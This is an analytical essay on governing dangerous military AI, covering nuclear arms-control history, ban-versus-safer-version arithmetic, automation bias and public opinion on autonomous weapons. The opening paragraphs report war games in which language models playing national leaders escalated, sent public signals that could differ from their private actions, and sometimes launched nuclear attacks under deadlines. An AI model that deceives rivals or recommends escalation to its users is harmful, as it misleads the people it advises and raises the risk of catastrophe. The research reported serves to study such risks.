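Researchers have also had language models play national leaders. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models then available tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 longer games with three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Laboratories have since released stronger models, so the results are weak evidence of how current ones would play.

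Each game set two nuclear-armed superpowers against each other. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then produced a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. They picked actions from 30 descriptions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear attack. Sometimes the software replaced an action with a more violent one to represent an accident, and told only the side that had supposedly caused it.

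Fear of catastrophe, or anything that worked like it, did little to stop escalation in these games. Over 329 turns, no model chose accommodation or withdrawal, though the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but occurred.

Deadlines, which applied in 12 of the 21 games, changed the results. Leaving aside games against a copy of itself, Claude Sonnet 4 won all its open-ended games and a third of those with a deadline. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but three-quarters of those with a deadline. It was fairly passive when it had time, but used strategic nuclear weapons when it would otherwise have lost at the deadline. In the two-state game, a deadline corresponds to making the loss from falling behind immediate.

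These simulations don't show what heads of government would do. Nobody dies in them, and a language model writing about a war may be continuing a familiar kind of story. The simulations also have a winner, which might encourage escalation. Payne says that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning, and he cites a study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts facing the same crisis. The results are more useful as evidence of the advice these models might give. A leader who consulted one under a deadline might get a recommendation that few human experts would make.

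### What fear of the bomb achieved

The history of nuclear weapons supports both sides. In June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to a new United Nations commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, inspect all countries, and punish violations, and no government could veto the punishment. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

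The Soviet Union wanted to reverse the order, banning bombs and destroying existing ones before arranging controls. It also refused to give up its veto. In December ten members of the commission approved a report based on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan then failed in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

Both governments must have known how terrible the weapon was, but each feared what would happen if it held back and the other did not. Under Baruch's sequence, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors while only the United States had the bomb. Under the Soviet sequence, the United States would have given up its lead before it could check anything. Perhaps no sequence would have worked, since Stalin had already decided to build a bomb, and the United States tested two in the Pacific while the commission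 was meeting.

Fear of catastrophe led to more agreement after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. During the crisis, a letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took about 12 hours to reach Washington and be decoded. In June 1963 the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, known as the hotline. In August they and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

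The hotline and the test ban left the rivalry almost untouched. The hotline didn't require either side to give up weapons. The test ban allowed underground tests, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. Each side could detect most of the forbidden tests from outside the other's territory, so neither had to let inspectors in. A complete ban failed partly because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year.

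The Cuban crisis was not the only cause of the test ban. Talks had begun in 1958, and by the early 1960s researchers were finding that children's teeth contained radioactive strontium from the tests. Parents could understand this harm and scientists could measure it, so the treaty gives some support to the rival claim about recurring harms. The crisis also strengthened the case for an arms race. Soviet leaders had been forced to withdraw from Cuba when they had far fewer nuclear weapons than the Americans, and they increased their stockpile from about 3,000 warheads in 1962 to about 40,000 in the mid-1980s.

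So a near miss can make rivals both more willing to talk and more determined to arm. Unlike the Baruch Plan, the agreements that survived the rivalry let each side keep its position in it and tell fairly easily whether the other was complying.

### Guardrails and winning

In November 2026 the American president and his treasury secretary spoke of both restraint and victory in AI. Donald Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi Jinping would create "joint guardrails" for AI, which his administration calls super intelligence, or SI. "Problem is, it may be too super," he said, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. Frudd (2026) reports that he also said at the press conference that "whoever wins SI wins".

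The two remarks are consistent in an assurance game. A leader who believes the winner takes everything has no reason to hold back alone, however dangerous the technology is, but may be glad to hold back if the rival does too. Trump has repeatedly warned that global governance of AI could hold the United States back in its race with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Before his September summit with Xi, he still expected no guardrails and wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", and he said China wanted the same (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)).

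The worst harm AI could cause did not change in those two months. KJZZ reports that Trump made his announcement while facing criticism over a growing number of U.S. technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House cyber director. If the outages influenced him, he was responding to frequent, visible failures, although he spoke of the technology's power.

Trump also told Fox News that he was open to reasonable rules but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", Frudd reports. If a life is valued at $8 million, the Environmental Protection Agency's figure, a rule that cost $2 trillion would be worth having if it prevented 250,000 expected deaths. It would do that if it lowered the chance of a disaster that would kill 25 million people by one percentage point. A president who feared such a disaster as much as a nuclear war might well accept that cost, so Trump's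 remark suggests either that he thinks the disaster very unlikely or that he doubts the rule would prevent it.

Scott Bessent treated restraint and the race as separate issues. Asked how Washington could cooperate with Beijing and still win, he said the matter had two "very different" components. On the race, he said, "We must stay ahead," according to Frudd. His forecast that competition will not affect the understanding on military decisions is plausible, because neither side has to slow its laboratories to honour it. The understanding is therefore closer to the hotline than to the Baruch Plan, and it is weak evidence of whether governments would accept a limit that made them lose their lead.

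The American government's actions that week looked more like racing. Hours before Bessent left for Asia, the administration restricted remote access to advanced American chips, which Chinese companies had been able to rent in other countries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). The restriction may slow China but not the United States, and Chinese officials could reasonably take it as a sign that Washington intends to win. China's embassy in Washington took a more general public position, calling for better coordination and for keeping AI "always under human control", as Reuters' *Trump says he and Xi want moderate AI rules* reports.

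Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng had planned to discuss standards for testing advanced models and a direct channel for AI emergencies. Neither government would give up much by opening the channel. Common testing standards would go further, especially if the two governments shared the results, because each could then see whether the other was holding back. Fudenberg and Koh's work suggests that this would make restraint easier to sustain. But the results would also show each government how close its rival was, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that learns its lead is small cuts back on safety.

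## When a less risky alternative exists

Even a government that trusted its rivals to hold back might not ban a dangerous use of AI if a less drastic measure would lower the risk. Premise 4 of the argument from severity is that no such measure would lower it enough. Alternatives can strengthen or weaken the case for a ban. If there is a substitute, meaning a different technology that does most of the same job, a ban would sacrifice little. A safer version of the same technology makes a ban look excessive. Protective measures, like sprinklers in a building, limit the damage when the technology fails without changing the technology itself, so they too can make a ban seem unnecessary.

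### A ban compared with a safer version

Suppose a state's missile warning system uses no AI and has a probability p0 of causing a catastrophe each year. An AI version would have a probability p1 and bring a yearly benefit b, such as earlier warning of a real attack. The catastrophe would cost C either way. A ban keeps the old system, which loses p0 × C a year on average. The AI version loses p1 × C on average but gains b. The ban is therefore better only if

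(p1 − p0) × C > b

The table uses invented numbers for illustration, with p0 set to 1 percent and b set to 5 (in the same units as C). A positive figure means the ban is better.

| C | Advantage of a ban if p1 = 0.8 percent | Advantage of a ban if p1 = 1.2 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −5.2 | −4.8 |
| 2,500 | −10 | 0 |
| 10,000 | −25 | 15 |
| 100,000 | −205 | 195 |

Greater severity strengthens the case for the ban if the AI version is riskier than the old system and weakens it if the AI version is safer. In the riskier case, the ban is better once C exceeds 2,500. Two governments could therefore agree on how bad the catastrophe would be, differ by less than half a percentage point about p1, and reach opposite conclusions, each citing severity. Catastrophe aversion can't settle their disagreement, because giving the event extra weight only makes C larger.

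Nobody knows such probabilities well enough to say which column is right. Barrett and colleagues' range for the yearly chance of a mistaken launch was far wider than the gap between the two columns. Experience would add little to that knowledge. If a government thought yearly risks of 0.8 and 1.2 percent equally likely, then used the AI version for 20 years without a catastrophe, its confidence in the lower figure should rise only from 50 to 52 percent.

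Before those 20 years, that government's best estimate of p1 would be 1 percent, the same as for the old system. C would then not affect the comparison, and the government should take the benefit. But severity would still be a reason to find out more. Suppose C is 10,000 and a test could reveal the true p1 before the decision. Without the test, adopting the AI version gains 5 a year on average. With the test, the government would gain 25 if the AI version proved safer, and would otherwise keep the old system and gain nothing, for an average of 12.5. The test is therefore worth 7.5 a year. At C = 100,000 it is worth 97.5. A worse catastrophe therefore greatly strengthens the case for testing first here, even though it does not always strengthen the case for a ban.

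The test would have to include the officers as well as the program. In the earlier example, the program prevented four out of five false alarms, but the yearly risk doubled because officers trusted it too much. If the government had tested only the program, it would have used the wrong column.

### Why the ozone treaty was easier than the climate treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, because they destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required wealthy countries to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. Sunstein pointed out in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the two dangers are much alike. Many countries emit the gases that threaten large-scale harm, the gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, and no country can solve either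 problem alone.

Governments nevertheless treated ozone depletion and climate change very differently. The US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously, 183 countries had ratified it by the time Sunstein wrote, and global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95 percent. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and its senators had voted 95 to 0 against a treaty of that kind. China joined without any duty to cut emissions, and many countries that had such a duty were not meeting it.

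Sunstein argues that the American government decided by comparing the costs and benefits to Americans. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that the Kyoto Protocol would cost the country about $325 billion and bring benefits of about $12 billion. Sunstein claims only that officials believed Kyoto was a bad deal, without endorsing any particular figures.

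American companies led in developing substitutes for CFCs, which kept the cost of the Montreal Protocol low. In the game between two racing states, a good substitute would shrink both g, the gain from racing alone, and l, the loss from being left behind, so each state would need less trust in the other to hold back. Sunstein argues that the United States would have gained by giving up CFCs even if no other country had done so.

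Severity still mattered, because the prospect of so many American deaths made the benefits so large. But climate change also threatens very large and lasting harm, and the same government did not accept a costly treaty to address it. The two cases fit a weaker form of premise 2, in which governments act on severe harm to their own people when acting is cheap. They don't show how much of Montreal's success came from the substitutes, because the expected benefits differed as well as the costs.

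According to Sunstein, the economist Scott Barrett puts more weight on enforcement and on leakage, the movement of polluting activities to other countries. Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to restrict trade in the chemicals with non-members, which made staying out costly. Magraw (2008), who led the Center for International Environmental Law, objected that cost-benefit analysis cannot meaningfully be applied to climate change. He also thought Sunstein had underestimated how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion. The second objection fits an explanation based on substitutes, since a coolant is much easier to replace than coal, oil and gas.

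AI as a whole resembles fossil fuels, because people use it for so many purposes that no single technology could replace it. Some military uses are more like CFCs, because they have substitutes. Missile submarines are hard to find, so they serve much of the same purpose as an automatic retaliation system such as Perimeter while leaving the decision to people. States that have them can give up automatic launch with little loss. Autonomy in drones also has a partial substitute. In Ukraine, both armies fly some drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, so the pilot stays in control even when the enemy jams radio signals. But the cable limits the drone's range, and each drone still needs a pilot.

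Whether a substitute exists depends partly on what governments do. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, cut back its research on alternatives in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and revived it in 1986, when new rules seemed likely. A government that waits for a substitute before it threatens a ban may therefore wait a long time. Substitutes can also cause harm. Hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs in many products, don't deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments amended the Montreal Protocol to reduce them too.

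### Does human approval make a system safer?

The usual safer version of a military AI system only gives advice or waits for a person's approval, and the public prefers this version. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey in which 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, said how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as automation increased. In every country it was lowest for a system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

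The survey can't isolate the effect of human approval, because the six uses also differed in purpose, from suggesting evacuation routes to identifying targets for air strikes. But people who considered lethal autonomy wrong in principle objected mainly to the fully autonomous weapon, not to military AI in general. Jungherr and colleagues expected people who saw greater risks in AI to be less supportive of its military use, but found that they were more supportive. They suggest that some people see military AI as dangerous but necessary.

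Requiring a human in the loop does not guarantee that a system is safer than the method it replaces, because reviewers differ in how many errors they catch. Suppose a program recommends 1,000 targets and ten are wrong. A careful reviewer who catches nine of the errors leaves one, while a careless reviewer who catches two leaves eight. If soldiers working without the program would have made five mistakes, the program is safer than the old method only with the careful reviewer.

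Even the careless reviewer is better than none, because errors fall from ten to eight. Governments that promise human approval usually compare it with full automation, which nearly always makes it look safer. To decide whether to adopt the program at all, they would have to compare it with the old method.

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. In an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, and some of the students had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to report an event, these students missed it about 41 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for students who had no aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though other instruments showed it was wrong. Students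 in a laboratory have less at stake than officers, but related experiments found similar errors among professional pilots.

A little knowledge of AI may make automation bias worse. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from a program. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with somewhat more experience tended to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off only among the most knowledgeable. Giving every officer in an army a short course on AI might therefore produce more automation bias than giving them no course at all.

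Military experience gives similar grounds for caution. In Iraq in 2003, the American Patriot air defence system misidentified a British and an American aircraft as missiles, and its crews fired on both, killing three airmen. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported on Lavender, a program that marked people as targets. Citing intelligence officers, the magazine said reviewers had often spent about 20 seconds on each person, though they knew the program was wrong in roughly one case in ten. The Israeli military disputed this account and said its analysts examined targets independently.

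Jungherr and colleagues, summarising earlier research, write that a person formally in the loop must also understand what the system is doing, monitor it, be able to step in, and answer for the result. A military could check part of this by inserting known errors into the recommendations and counting how many the reviewers reject. It could then estimate p1 for the program and its reviewers together.

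### Could autonomous weapons spare civilians?

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that autonomous weapons could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until the target is clear. It can combine data from many sensors faster than a person can, and it doesn't feel fear or anger. Arkin cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which fewer than half agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. If he is right, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths.

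Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, denied that machines could reliably tell civilians from fighters or judge whether an attack would do excessive harm. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, agree that no existing technology can identify lawful targets as well as humans can, but accept that a future one might. The philosopher Peter Asaro objected even to an accurate machine because he thought only a person who understands what a life is worth should decide to take one, so better software can't resolve his objection. Arkin's defenders can reply that a dead civilian's family may care little whether a person or a program made the mistake, and that following Asaro's principle could lead to more civilian deaths.

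Arkin's comparison also leaves out remote-controlled drones. Their pilots are out of danger too, and could use the same sensors and get advice from the same software. Most of the advantages Arkin described are therefore reasons to give people better tools. Autonomy adds something only when the enemy cuts the pilot's link to the drone or a decision is needed faster than a person can make it.

The harm to civilians depends on the number of attacks as well as their accuracy. Suppose an army makes 1,000 strikes a year and hits civilians by mistake in 50 of them, or 5 percent. Autonomous weapons might halve the error rate to 2.5 percent. But if they are cheap and put no soldiers at risk, commanders might order 3,000 strikes a year, and 75 would hit civilians.

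A weapon could also spare civilians in most battles and still make a war between states more likely, for example by firing on a rival's patrol during a crisis. In the formula, the civilians it spares belong in b and the accidental war belongs in C. Evidence that Arkin is right about civilians would not show whether p1 is below p0.

### What people choose when the alternative changes

In 2016 Horowitz published experiments on how Americans' views of autonomous weapons depend on context. Among respondents given no context, 48 percent opposed the weapons, 38 percent supported them, and the rest were unsure. Support rose when respondents read that rivals were developing such weapons, or that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the other options. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), Horowitz concluded that public opposition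 depends on how leaders and campaigners present the issue.

The political scientist Charli Carpenter, whose own survey had found that most Americans opposed the weapons, criticised the design in *how not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). Horowitz had given people reasons to favour the weapons, but had not told anyone that the weapons might malfunction or kill civilians indiscriminately. Horowitz replied that Carpenter had already shown how strong the opposition was, so he wanted to test whether anything could weaken it. He acknowledged that his respondents were a convenience sample and did not represent the whole population. The experiments therefore show that opposition can weaken, but not what people would think after a debate in which they heard both sides.

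A larger poll found a similar effect of rivalry. In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults about developing AI-enabled weapons, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Thirty-nine percent were in favour and 48 percent against, almost the same as in Horowitz's study. Support rose to 53 percent if another country was developing such weapons. A rival's weapons don't make American ones any safer, so the additional supporters were responding to the danger of falling behind.

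Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested the effect of safety itself. In June 2022 they asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-backed operation against insurgents in a Nigerian village. The commander could send a remotely piloted drone or an autonomous one. The researchers told different groups different things about the risk that each drone would mistake civilians for insurgents, then asked which drone the commander should use.

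| What people read about the risk to civilians | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 percent |
| Both drones carry the same risk | About 13 percent |
| The piloted drone is somewhat riskier | About 61 percent |
| The piloted drone is much riskier | About 66 percent |

Only the first figure comes directly from the study. The others are estimates from its odds ratios, which compare each group with the one before. Learning that the piloted drone was somewhat riskier multiplied the odds of choosing the autonomous one by about ten. Learning that it was much riskier made no further significant difference. People seem to have cared which drone was safer but hardly at all about how much safer it was. Similarly, the people in Desvousges's experiment cared about saving birds but not about how many.

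A separate group of 300 Americans, who read nothing about the risks, guessed on average that the autonomous drone would misidentify targets 55 percent of the time and the piloted one 37 percent. This explains only some of the initial dislike of autonomous weapons, because people who thought the risks about equal still tended to prefer the piloted drone. Telling participants that officers would be accountable for unlawful deaths had no significant effect. Participants who worried more about human dignity were less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but many of them still chose it when the piloted drone was riskier.

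*Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, extended the work to Brazil, Germany and China as well as the United States. People in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, and Chinese respondents were the most supportive of using autonomous weapons overall. If these weapons become demonstrably more accurate than piloted ones, public support for a ban could therefore fall quickly in several countries.

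For some weapons, though, a safer version does less to gain public support. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) asked 1,046 Americans to judge military strikes that varied at random in civilian casualties, effectiveness and type of weapon. Casualties mattered most, but people also ranked the weapons, from cyberattacks and conventional strikes at the top to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons at the bottom. They often favored a strike with a weapon they preferred, even when a strike with one they disliked would be more effective or less deadly.

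Allison and colleagues did not study autonomous weapons, but their results suggest that an established stigma can outlast the facts that first justified it. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka's results suggest that autonomous weapons do not yet carry such a stigma. Campaigners who want a lasting ban may therefore have to win it before the weapons become more accurate than people.

### Protection instead of limits

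In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend protecting society through resilience, which means preparing before a harm occurs to limit the damage. They prefer this to nonproliferation, their term for keeping powerful AI in a few hands. They think governments will find nonproliferation hard to enforce as models become cheaper to build, and that it would leave society dependent on a few companies whose failures could affect everyone. Many of the defences they favour have little to do with the AI model. For example, an email filter can stop a fraudulent message whoever wrote it, whereas a model's developer often can't tell whether a user wants the text for fraud or for marketing.

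In the comparison with a ban, resilience makes C smaller. In the case where p1 is 1.2 percent, b is 5 and C is 10,000, preparations that prevent half the damage leave a loss of 5,000. That is still above the threshold of 2,500, so the ban is better. Preparations that prevent 80 percent leave a loss of 2,000, so the government should allow the AI version, provided the preparations don't cost more than the gain from allowing it.

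Hospitals that keep paper records and spare generators might limit the harm from a cyberattack. In an engineered pandemic, early detection and fast vaccine production could save many people, though not the first victims. But preparation can do little about irreversible harm, and a nuclear war could destroy the protections themselves.

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on familiar engineering safeguards as well as recovery. One such safeguard is to give an AI system only the access it needs for its task. In nuclear command, that principle would keep AI away from launch authority, as supporters of a ban also want. The two sides therefore disagree more about powerful general-purpose models, because Narayanan and Kapoor think the catastrophic scenarios are too speculative to justify restricting who may build such models.

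Between nuclear rivals, protecting people can raise the risk. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that strictly limited defences against long-range missiles, partly because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to strike first. Protecting the means of retaliation reduces the chance of a mistaken launch without banning any software. A leader whose submarines would survive an attack can wait to learn whether an alarm is real instead of deciding within three minutes. The United States and Russia have had such submarines for decades, yet both still keep land-based missiles that they could launch on warning of an attack.
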